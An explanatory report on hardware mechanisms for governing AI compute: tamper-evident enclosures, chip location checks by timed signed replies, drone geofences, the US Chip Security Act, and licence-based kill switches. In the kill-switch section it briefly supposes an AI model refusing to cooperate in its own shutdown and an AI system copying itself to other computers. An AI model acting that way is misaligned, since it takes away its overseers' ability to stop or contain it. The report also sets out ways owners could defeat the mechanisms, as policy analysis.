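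*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that is in one respect more worrying, because it uses only software and requires no physical access to the chip's circuits. The attack extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Tamper sensors would not have detected it. A proof that the key-handling logic never releases the secret could rule out such an attack, if the proof covered the flaws involved.

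The physical attacks are weaker evidence against flexHEG because they worked on servers whose memory was exposed. FlexHEG would put the memory inside the enclosure, so an attacker would first have to get past the tamper sensors. The attacks do show that today's commercial chips cannot protect an attestation key from a determined owner.

### Open problems and new hardware

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers how rival states could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. In this study, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification, three technical and three based on people, such as whistleblowers. They conclude that security features inside AI chips still pose "unsolved technical problems", along with severe security challenges such as untrusted suppliers. Their list of open hardware challenges includes:

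- checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design
- developing open, thoroughly vetted designs for secure start-up, confidential computing and tamper-proofing on the chip
- building devices that intercept the data passing between chips, the category in which they place flexHEG
- building tamper-proof enclosures for servers.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible approach to every problem they identified. But they expect that states could get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress on these problems.

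In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could find no public details of how Nvidia might encrypt the fast links between its newest chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a working system that encrypts these links and releases the chips' session keys only after attestation succeeds. This helps with flexHEG's encrypted communication, but not with its enclosure.

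In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, intended to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that the protection covers the back of the chip and is part of the silicon. The chips belong to AMD's range for edge devices, not to the large accelerators in AI data centres, but they show that a major chipmaker will build in physical protection when it sees a market for it.

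### When self-destruction helps the attacker

Tegmark and Omohundro concede that there is a denial-of-service risk, and it would be easy to exploit. A saboteur could disable a rack of expensive chips by drilling a small hole in the enclosure instead of destroying the chips.

Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and their response completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. A hacker then couldn't send a self-destruct command, but might still be able to affect what the sensors measure. For example, someone who took control of a data centre's cooling system could raise the temperature until every enclosure reacted.

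False alarms could do similar damage without an attacker. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each with ten independent sensors, and each sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If any single alarm destroys the chip, the data centre loses about 100 chips a day. If it takes alarms from two sensors on the same day to destroy a chip, the data centre loses only about 16 a year. But an attacker can then set off one sensor without destroying the chip, and only has to avoid or disable the others. The estimate of 16 a year is also too low if one event, such as a power surge, can set off several sensors at once.

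Erasing only the keys would do less damage than burning out the circuits, which is permanent. Inspectors could still examine the device, and the manufacturer might be able to give it new keys. This approach suits agreements that rely on inspection. But it would not be enough against an owner willing to break the rules openly if the chip could still compute without its keys.

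## Geofencing chips and drones

A geofence limits where a device may operate. For AI chips, its main purpose is to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so smugglers buy them in other countries and move them there. Chips in data centres rarely move, but their owners may lie about where they are. Drone geofences keep aircraft away from places such as airports. Operators usually want their drones to stop at the boundary, though a drone can reach it in seconds.

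### A satellite receiver in the chip

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed hardware with built-in rules about where it can operate and a GPS module to measure its location. They wrote that this "could provably guarantee non-proliferation". Engineers could easily prove that the chip runs only when the module reports coordinates inside the permitted area, but that proof would not ensure that the coordinates are true.

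GPS satellites broadcast the time and their positions, and a receiver calculates its own position from the arrival times of several signals. Civilian signals are unencrypted, so anyone with a small transmitter can broadcast stronger imitations. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an attack that cost about $200. It also describes University of Texas researchers who steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. An owner could use the same method to run a chip in a forbidden country while its GPS module reported a permitted one.

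Signing GPS coordinates doesn't protect against faked GPS signals, because the coordinates are already false when the chip signs them. Some earlier designs read GPS coordinates into protected hardware, but *D-GATE* (2023), a scheme for restricting use by place and time, rejects GPS because attackers can manipulate it. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation messages, which makes signals harder to forge, but an attacker can still record real signals and rebroadcast them after a delay.

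GPS also works badly for honest owners. Its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out. The owner would have to run a cable from an antenna on the roof, and a cheat could feed false signals into that cable. Receivers that resist forgery exist, but IAPS notes that they typically need extra parts, such as several antennas, which probably won't fit on an AI chip.

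### Timing a signed reply

A more promising method is to time the chip's reply to a message. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back. Nobody can sign the number before receiving it, and no signal travels faster than light.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives t milliseconds after the question left, the two messages together travelled at most 300·t km. Half of that was the outward journey, so the chip is at most

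150·t km

from the server. In optical fibre, light travels at about 200 km per millisecond, which gives a limit of 100·t km. A reply after 4 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 600 km, or within 400 km if the messages travelled through fibre all the way.

The 600 km limit follows from physics, but the 400 km limit holds only if the owner has no link faster than fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light, so a chip nearly 600 km away could reply within 4 milliseconds over a direct chain of radio links and appear to be within 400 km. Anyone who uses the 400 km limit has to state in the adversary model that the owner has no faster link.

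The time the chip takes to sign also counts. The commercial signing devices in Athalye and colleagues' comparison produced about 13 signatures per second, or one every 77 milliseconds. At that speed, even a chip right next to the server would get a limit of about 11,500 km. Faster processors reduce the problem, and distance-bounding protocols, which Brands and Chaum introduced in 1993, remove the signature from the timed part altogether. One version works like this:

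1. The chip picks 64 secret bits and sends the server a commitment to them, which fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The server sends 64 random bits, one at a time. The chip instantly answers 0 if the server's bit equals its own secret bit, and 1 if it doesn't. The server times each answer.
3. The chip reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange.

A distant chip could appear closer only by answering before the server's bit arrived, so it would have to guess the bit. An impostor near the server would have to guess the chip's secret bit. Either way, the chance of getting all 64 answers right is one in 2^64.

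The guarantee is then:

A chip that replies to a server within t milliseconds is within 150·t km of it, provided that nothing else has the chip's key and the server's location and clock are correct.

The owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so delay can make the chip look farther away but never nearer. For example, adding 6 milliseconds to a 4-millisecond reply raises the chip's maximum possible distance from 600 km to 1,500 km. A smuggler can therefore use delay to create doubt about where a chip is, but not to fake proof that it is somewhere else.

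Network congestion also only adds delay, so the server can send hundreds of questions and keep the fastest reply. That reply gives the tightest limit on distance and is as reliable as the others.

### Combining several servers

Each server's limit defines a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all the circles. Suppose two servers are 1,000 km apart and each gets a reply after 4 milliseconds. Their circles each have a radius of 600 km and overlap in a region 200 km wide and about 660 km long. A third server could narrow the region further.

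Some methods instead estimate the most likely location from typical internet delays. This usually gives a smaller area, but an owner can shift the estimate by delaying replies to some servers more than others. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues in which attackers moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of escaping detection. The circles are safe from this attack because delays only make them bigger, so the true location always remains in the overlap. If the overlap grows to include a forbidden country, the chip fails the check.

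For export controls, it is enough to show that a chip isn't in a restricted country. The time allowed for the chip's reply depends on how far the server is from that country's border. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, so a chip that replies to a server in Seoul within 4 milliseconds can't be in Qingdao. North Korea is only about 50 km from Seoul, so ruling it out would require a reply within a third of a millisecond. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a server there would need a reply within two-thirds of a millisecond. When the border is this near, the server has to be very close to the chips.

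The servers are part of the trusted base. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test with 169 responding measurement probes, one of which answered in less than a millisecond although its registered location was much too far away for that. The register was wrong, and the method discarded the probe because it disagreed with the others. Deliberate errors are harder to handle. According to research by Jiang and colleagues, cited by IAPS, an attacker who controls a third of the servers can shift a chip's apparent location by about 700 km.

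### Copied keys and colluding devices

The timing shows only that someone who has the key is nearby, so an owner with a copied key can answer from a laptop next to the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting this key the main security issue for the approach.

A protocol that relies only on classical messages, meaning ordinary data that anyone can copy, cannot reliably catch the laptop, even if it asks for answers to several servers at the same moment. In 2009 Chandran and colleagues proved that several colluding devices can always defeat such a protocol by imitating one device at a place where none of them is.

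Two devices could together fake a chip's location along a straight line. Suppose the owner claims that the chip is midway between two servers, one 500 km to the west and the other 500 km to the east. Each server sends half of a question, timed so that both halves reach the claimed location at time 0. A chip at that location would answer immediately, and its answer would reach both servers at 1.67 milliseconds. The owner instead puts one device 100 km west of the claimed location and another 100 km east of it, each with a copy of the key.

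1. The western half of the question reaches the western device at −0.33 milliseconds. The device keeps a copy and sends another to the eastern device, 200 km away, where it arrives at 0.33 milliseconds.
2. The eastern device already has the other half, so it can now work out the answer. It sends the answer to the eastern server, 400 km away.
3. The answer arrives 1.33 milliseconds later, at 1.67 milliseconds, exactly when the server expects it. The western device answers the western server in the same way.

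Adding servers or making the question harder doesn't help, because the owner can add devices and each device can do whatever the honest chip would have done. Chandran and colleagues found a method that works if attackers can store only a limited part of a very large burst of data, but that is a strong assumption about an owner with a data centre.

The theorem doesn't apply to a chip that still has the only copy of its key, because the other devices can't produce its signature. So the distance limit is sound, but it depends entirely on the tamper protection around the key. The key also has to stay attached to the circuits that do the computing. Otherwise the owner could leave the part with the key in Malaysia and take the rest to China.

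### How accurate the method is in practice

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. It also reports that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul. At 150 km per millisecond, a reply after 356 milliseconds places the chip within 53,400 km, a radius that covers the whole Earth.

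The method's accuracy therefore depends mainly on the number of servers and their distance from the chips. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km. One recent algorithm achieved a median error under 10 km with very good server coverage, but that figure is for estimates, which an owner can manipulate, rather than proved limits. In experiments with real network timings, Brass and Aarne found that the strict speed-of-light limit would often fail to clear a nearby machine, perhaps more than half the time.

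Assuming that traffic moves at its usual speed shrinks the circles, but it lets an owner cheat by leasing dark fibre, a private line without the detours and congestion of the public internet. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which someone with a large smuggled cluster could afford. Putting more servers near the chips is a safer way to shrink the circles, because even a private line can't beat the 150·t limit. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

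The method has already worked in a basic form. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) mentions a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a version that times communication with its own servers. Neither can locate an unpowered chip, such as one in a crate or a warehouse, because it doesn't reply.

### Cost and physical inspections

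Most of the work is in software. AI chips already have keys and network connections, so a firmware update might be enough. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the update would not be much work for Nvidia. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a simple system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even this higher estimate is small compared with the profits of the large chipmakers.

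The most recent detailed assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They compared methods by whether their results can be verified, how accurate and secure they are, and how easily inspectors can repeat them. They preferred timed replies to GPS-style methods, video inspections and posting chips to an inspector, and concluded that a central system, backed by physical inspections, was feasible at a "non-trivial cost". The system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But they warned that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

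Inspections and timed replies cover some of each other's weaknesses. In a 2026 indictment described by Avellar and Grunewald, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of helping to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to fool inspectors. A dummy has no private key, so it could not have signed a random number. If somebody has copied a chip's key, a signed reply doesn't prove that the chip is there, but an inspector can open the server and check.

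Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random return requests, in which a regulator would pick a few serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. This would tie a physical chip to a location without sending an inspector to the data centre, although embassy or consular staff would still have to recognise fakes.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative that needs no landmark servers, in which systems regularly check whether their neighbours are still there. If smugglers removed a few machines, the others would detect it. But a group of machines that moved together would still pass, so the method can confirm that they are together but can't establish their location.

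Even a perfect location check would leave a large gap, because a chip in a permitted country can do work over the internet for a customer anywhere in the world. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat checks on who buys and uses the chips as a separate problem.

### Reporting a location or refusing to run

A true geofence would make a chip refuse to run outside the permitted area. A chip that only reports its location can alert a regulator to a possible violation, but it keeps working while somebody investigates. IAPS compares a geofenced chip to printers that accept only ink cartridges sold for the same region. It also mentions a milder version, which would slow the chip's connections to other chips until the owner explained the problem.

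For a chip that refuses to run, the specification could be:

The chip never computes for more than 24 hours after its last successful location check.

This is a safety property, and engineers could try to prove that the chip's control logic obeys it. To obey it, the chip would need a trustworthy clock and a way to tell a fresh approval from a recording of an old one. The rule would also have to be fail-closed, because otherwise a smuggler could get around it by unplugging the network cable.

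Errors do much more harm under a fail-closed rule, which stops a chip automatically when it fails a check. Suppose smugglers have moved 500 of a country's 100,000 AI chips abroad, and every smuggled chip fails its daily check. If 1% of the legitimate chips also fail, there are about 1,500 failures, and only a third are smuggled chips. That list would be useful to investigators, but a fail-closed rule would also stop about 1,000 legitimate chips. Repeating the check would clear chips that failed because of brief network congestion, but not those in a data centre with permanently slow routes.

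Some data centres are also deliberately kept off the internet. Inspectors can visit these under a reporting rule, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks in the United States, mentions on-site audits as an option. A chip that needs an outside server to run would not work there unless the owner installed a trusted server on site.

As with tamper-evident enclosures, reports may deter a company that fears exposure but not a government that doesn't mind getting caught. Only a chip that stops working would affect such a government, which would also have the most resources to extract the key. IAPS thinks reporting is still worthwhile, because smugglers make mistakes and even a determined state would have to spend money to keep up the deception. It compares the method to a spam filter, which people use even though it misses some spam.

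### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. It would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026.

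The March text allows timed replies but does not require them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a chip security mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Timed replies and periodic on-site audits both qualify. The Commerce Department would decide which of about four options to require, and one would be enough. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

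The deadlines are also long. Commerce would have a year after enactment to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and, if it chose to require them, up to two more years to do so. Stronger protection could therefore take four years from enactment to arrive.

The Act concerns reporting, not geofencing in the strict sense. An earlier version, quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, stated that it did not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The campaigners cite this clause to answer Nvidia's complaint about back doors and kill switches.

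In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, questioned whether the checks are possible, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

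Foster's account is second-hand, but it fits what Nvidia has done publicly. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Customers choose whether to use it, so a smuggler could leave it off. It is therefore hard to defend calling a basic timing check "infeasible", though the word is fairer for a system that would reliably catch a well-funded state.

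By December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Lawmakers had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, as Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) notes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. The text includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to a Bloomberg report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). On December 9, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that both chambers still had to hold their final votes. Negotiators may have changed the March wording, including the deadlines.

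In 2027, Foster plans to propose a much stricter requirement that a chip verify a licence before it can connect. That would combine location checks with a form of remote shutdown.

### How much room a drone needs to stop

Tegmark and Omohundro give "a plane refusing to fly into buildings" as an example of provably compliant hardware. For a small drone, engineers can get quite close to this. The drone carries a map of the permitted area, measures its position many times a second and brakes before it reaches the edge. The specification is that the drone's true position is always inside the area.

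To satisfy it, the drone has to start braking early enough. Suppose it flies straight at the boundary at speed v. Three distances add up:

- **Reaction.** Up to t seconds pass between a position measurement and full braking, because the computer and motors need time. The drone covers v·t in that time.
- **Braking.** If the drone loses speed at a rate a, it stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a).
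- **Position error.** The drone may be closer to the boundary than it thinks, by up to e metres.

The necessary buffer is therefore

v·t + v²/(2a) + e.

A drone flying at 20 m/s with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds travels 10 m before it starts braking, and another 40 m while braking at 5 m/s². Adding 5 m for position error gives a margin of 55 m. If the drone always brakes when its measured distance to the boundary falls to 55 m, it will stop inside the area.

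Braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The same drone needs 185 m at 40 m/s and 10 m at 5 m/s. A park less than 110 m wide has no point 55 m from both sides, so the drone could not fly at 20 m/s anywhere in it. A practical controller would slow the drone near the boundary.

The proof is an induction like the one for the electronic lock. At the start, the drone has enough room to stop. At each measurement, the controller lets it continue only if it will still have enough room at the next one, so it always has enough room. If the drone can speed up between measurements, v must be the highest speed it could reach in that time.

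The theorem assumes that the drone can brake at 5 m/s² or more. A strong tailwind could reduce the braking rate below that, and a failed motor could prevent braking altogether. Some systems handle this by cutting the power, but a falling drone keeps moving forward. Without air resistance, a drone falling from 100 m would take about 4.5 seconds to reach the ground, and at 20 m/s it would travel about 90 m forward in that time. The buffer would then have to be about 105 m instead of 55 m.

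Forged satellite signals are a more serious problem, because they can make the position error far larger than 5 m. In 2012, researchers from the University of Texas showed that they could mislead a small helicopter drone with forged signals. The buffer formula protects against operator mistakes and autopilot failures, but not against someone who controls what the drone's receiver picks up.

### NASA's Safeguard and PolyCARP

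NASA's Langley Research Center developed a safety device for drones called Safeguard, which Dill, Young and colleagues described in 2016. Before a flight, the operator loads the areas the drone must stay inside or outside, along with limits such as a maximum height. Safeguard has its own position sensors and runs independently of the autopilot. If the drone gets too close to a boundary, Safeguard sends a warning so the autopilot can turn the drone back. If that doesn't work, Safeguard can end the flight.

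This separation makes verification much easier. An autopilot is a large program that changes often, but nobody has to prove anything about it as long as Safeguard can overrule it. Moon and Varshney left the AI model out of their proof for the same reason. Dill, Young and colleagues limited Safeguard to a small set of functions that engineers could verify. They also planned for other sources of position data, because some uses need more reliability than GPS offers.

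Geofencing software has to decide whether a drone, treated as a point, is inside a polygon that marks the permitted area. One method is to imagine standing at the point and turning to follow the boundary all the way round. A person doing this makes one full turn if the point is inside the polygon and no net turn if it is outside. In the PolyCARP project, NASA researchers wrote algorithms for such questions and proved them correct with the proof assistant PVS. The project also covers moving polygons, which can represent storms that an aircraft has to avoid.

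A proof that assumes exact arithmetic isn't enough, because computers round numbers. Suppose the software uses the sign of a number to decide which side of an edge the drone is on. If the exact value is 0.0000001 but the rounding error can be as large as 0.000001, the software may compute the wrong sign and therefore the wrong side.

In 2019 Moscato, Titolo and colleagues addressed this for one of the point-in-polygon algorithms. They worked out how large the rounding errors could get and produced a C program that gives a warning whenever an error might change the answer. They then proved that if the program returns "inside" or "outside" without a warning, exact arithmetic would give the same answer. A fail-closed drone can treat a warning as "outside". It then loses a strip of usable space near the boundary, but the strip is negligible beside a 55 m buffer.

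These proofs cover the calculation, but not whether the position is correct, the operator loaded the right map or the device can stop the motors. Engineers have to establish those things by testing. The map can easily be out of date when authorities close the airspace around a wildfire at short notice.

### DJI's change of policy

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used enforced geofences for about a decade. Its software could prevent a drone from taking off in or flying into a restricted zone unless the pilot had permission to unlock the zone. In January 2025 DJI ended this in the United States. It replaced its own map with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration and turned the restricted zones into warning zones, where pilots see an alert they can dismiss. DJI had made similar changes in parts of Europe in 2024.

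DJI argued that pilots, not manufacturers, should be responsible for where drones fly. It also pointed out that authorities now have Remote ID, a system in which drones broadcast their identity and position. US rules had never required manufacturers to install geofences, so DJI was free to remove them. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former policy head, criticised the decision and warned that it could matter most for pilots who know little about airspace restrictions.

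Even a perfect proof of the geofence would not have prevented the change, because DJI could still have removed the fence with a software update. A guarantee for a drone or a chip therefore also needs a rule about who may change the software, such as the flexHEG design's requirement that several parties sign each update.

With warnings and Remote ID, the United States can now detect drone violations but not prevent them, which is roughly what the Chip Security Act would allow for chips. Detection can come too late, as it did when a drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles four days before DJI's announcement. The collision tore a hole in the aircraft's wing and put it out of service while the fires were still burning. Investigators identified the pilot later.

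## Kill switches, throttles and expiry dates

The most obvious kill switch shuts a chip down when it receives a "stop" message, but the chip's owner can block the message by unplugging the network cable. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown locations.

The alternative is a chip that needs regular permission to keep running. An issuer supplies short-lived permissions, called tokens or licences, and the chip stops when they run out, so an owner who blocks new ones only makes it stop sooner. Some trains work in a similar way, braking if the driver lets go of a handle.

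This design also makes the guarantee easier to prove, because "the chip never runs without a valid permission" is a safety property of the chip alone. A guarantee that the chip stops when told would depend on a network that the owner may control. The check must be somewhere the AI model cannot alter it, because a model that has to cooperate in its own shutdown can refuse.

### Crypto-fed computation

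Tegmark and Omohundro credit the physicist Anthony Aguirre with the idea of feeding tokens to chips. Aguirre's *Crypto-fed Computation* (2022) proposes locks inside powerful chips that require a steady stream of cryptographic keys. Without new keys, a chip would slow to a small fraction of its normal speed or stop. The keys' supplier could be a company's own security team or an outside agency. It would see how much computation each user was doing and could end it by withholding keys.

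Aguirre, who claimed no expertise in designing such systems, sketched three versions:

- **Coins.** The chips have a digital wallet and must destroy some of its tokens to do a given amount of work. The supplier controls them by refilling the wallet or leaving it empty. Aguirre was unsure how a chip could tell a real record of destroyed tokens from a fake one.
- **Signed messages.** The chip asks a separate controller for permission to do N more computations, and each side checks the other's signature.
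- **Stored fingerprints.** The issuer picks secret random numbers and builds a fingerprint of each into the chip. A fingerprint is easy to compute from its number but practically impossible to reverse. To permit more work, the issuer reveals a number, and the chip checks it against the stored fingerprints and then crosses that one off. The hardware is simple, but the chip can never do more work in its lifetime than its fingerprints allow.

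### Offline licensing

Later designs mostly use signed messages. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed chips that need an operating licence. A government or an international regulator could issue the licences and cut off a user by refusing to renew one, as Knight (2024) reported in Wired.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that a firmware update could add to existing chips. Each licence contains the chip's ID, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles (ticks of the processor's clock) and the regulator's signature. The chip then does the following:

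1. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, and that its number is higher than any the chip has used before.
3. It records the number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It counts the meter down as it works. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

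Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, or about 5.8 days of continuous work at two billion cycles a second. A chip that loses power also loses the rest of its licence.

The scheme is called "offline" because the chip never has to connect to the regulator. An owner can request licences by email and carry them to an isolated data centre on a storage device. Whoever delivers a licence can delay it but not forge it. Petrie would let chipmakers distribute licences but not decide who gets them, because a company might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity.

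Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. The licensing firmware would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some graphics cards in 2021, because it wouldn't have to recognise what kind of work the chip is doing. But Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one of its cards. The same mistake with licensing firmware could be permanent for some chips, since owners with the faulty version could decline later updates.

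### Thousands of small locks

A more basic weakness of firmware is that one successful physical attack on the start-up check can disable the whole scheme. Petrie's 2025 design instead scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each controls a minor but essential function, such as the direction data travels. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

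Each block produces its own random number and accepts a licence only if the issuer has signed that number, so an old licence is useless. An attacker also has to defeat the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Suppose an attack works on any one block 99% of the time and the chip has 1,000 blocks. If the attempts are independent, the chance of defeating them all in one go is about one in 23,000. A design flaw shared by every block would invalidate this calculation, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography.

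The logic of a block is simple enough for a short proof. Let G be the number of operations that licences have permitted since the chip was switched on, U the number it has used, and A the number left on the meter. All three start at zero. A valid licence adds the same amount to G and A, and each operation moves one unit from A to U. So A + U = G at all times. The block halts when A reaches zero, so A is never negative, and therefore

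U ≤ G.

The block never does more work than its licences permit. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature and that the random numbers don't repeat. To extend the result to the whole chip, engineers also have to show that all useful computation passes through the blocks, which Petrie would check by auditing the chip's layout. This requirement resembles the effect exclusivity assumption for agent frameworks.

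The main design stores only a public key on the chip, so there is no secret to extract, and the attacks that stole attestation keys from commercial servers would not unlock it. But a random number on its own doesn't identify the chip it came from. An owner with approval for 1,000 chips could submit numbers from 1,000 smuggled ones instead. The issuer could limit how many chips the owner runs, but would need a signed identity from each chip to know which chips they were. Each chip would then need a secret key and a tamper-proof enclosure to protect it.

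### How long the chip keeps running

A meter that counts cycles limits how much work a chip does, but not how long the licence lasts. If an owner used the chip for only an hour a day and never cut the power, a licence for 5.8 days of work would last more than four months. The designers need a clock to make chips stop by a deadline.

Suppose a token is valid for a time L, counted from the moment the chip creates the random number in its request. Three things determine when the chip stops:

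- **Token life.** The issuer can sign the number only after the chip has created it, so the countdown is already running when the issuer signs.
- **Clock drift.** The chip's clock may run slow. If it is wrong by at most a fraction ρ, a period that the clock measures as L really lasts at most L(1 + ρ).
- **Check interval.** The chip checks the time every c seconds, so it may run for up to c seconds after the token expires.

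The chip therefore stops at most

L(1 + ρ) + c

after the issuer signs the last token. For a token life of one hour, a drift of 0.01% and a check every 10 seconds, this is 3,600 × 1.0001 + 10 = 3,610.36 seconds, or about one hour and ten seconds.

The figure for ρ has to allow for tampering as well as ordinary drift. If an owner can slow the clock to half speed, ρ is 1 and the chip can run for two hours.

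The bound fails if the countdown starts only when the chip uses a token, because the owner can then stockpile tokens. With m tokens in reserve, the chip can run for up to m·L(1 + ρ) + c after the issuer stops supplying them. A thousand one-hour tokens would last almost 42 days. Petrie's firmware design has this problem, because a licence stays valid until its chip uses it. Petrie proposes that regulators require signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

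With the security blocks, an owner could also stockpile allowance on the chip itself by repeatedly requesting licences, because each new one adds to the meter. Aguirre noted the same risk of "over-requesting" in 2022. The issuer could limit how often it signs licences, or the designers could make each licence replace the remaining time instead of adding to it. If the countdown also starts when the chip creates the random number, a licence saved for later will have expired by the time anyone uses it.

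### Throttles and mortal AI

The same tokens can slow a chip without stopping it. An H100 can perform about 7.1 × 10^18 simple operations an hour. If the issuer supplies tokens for only a tenth of that each hour, the chip runs at 10% of its capacity on average. It could still work at full speed for six minutes and then wait, because the throttle limits only the hourly total. Lowering its peak speed would require smaller, more frequent tokens.

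Tegmark and Omohundro suggest issuing tokens through a hierarchy. A regulator would give a project a fixed supply, and the project would divide it among its own chips. The regulator could then limit the whole project without knowing what each chip was doing.

A "mortal" AI is a program with an expiry date. It needs a chip with a clock that the owner cannot set back, and the chip must not run the program if it has lost power and can no longer establish the time. The expiry date works only on hardware that checks it, so someone who copies the program to an ordinary chip and removes the date can run it indefinitely.

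### Short tokens and long outages

A short token life stops a chip quickly, but it also means that a brief failure at the issuer can stop every chip that follows the rules. With the same clock and check interval as before, the trade-off looks like this:

| Token life | Longest run after the last token | Issuer outage that stops every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute 10 seconds | over 1 minute |
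| 1 hour | 1 hour 10 seconds | over 1 hour |
| 1 day | 1 day 19 seconds | over 1 day |
| 90 days | 90 days 13 minutes | over 90 days |

Chips can reduce the risk by renewing their tokens early. A chip that replaces its one-hour token every ten minutes has at least 50 minutes left when an outage begins. But no renewal schedule helps if the outage lasts longer than the token.

The right token life depends on what the switch is for. A delay of a few days hardly matters if the aim is to make smuggled chips worthless, but even an hour may be too long if an AI system is copying itself to other computers. Petrie is mainly concerned with unauthorised use of chips and suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Aguirre's option of slowing chips down instead of switching them off could also keep essential services running at reduced speed during an outage.

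Short-lived tokens also mean more work for the issuer. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That requires two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Hourly tokens would require twelve times as many.

### Requiring several signatures

If one organisation holds the signing key, it can stop every chip without anyone else's agreement, and anyone who steals the key can license any chip. For both designs, Petrie therefore considers requiring several parties to sign each licence, like the k-of-n rule for flexHEG updates.

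The choice of k determines how easy it is to stop the chips as well as how hard it is to license them. Because the parties stop chips by refusing to sign, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to shut them down. Suppose there are five parties:

- If one signature is enough, a thief needs only one key, and all five parties must refuse before the chips stop.
- If three must sign, a thief needs three keys, and three refusals stop the chips.
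- If all five must sign, a thief needs all five keys, but any one party can shut down every chip.

The same arithmetic applies to outages. If each party is independently unavailable 1% of the time, a scheme that needs all five parties is down about 4.9% of the time, compared with about 0.001% for one that needs any three of the five.

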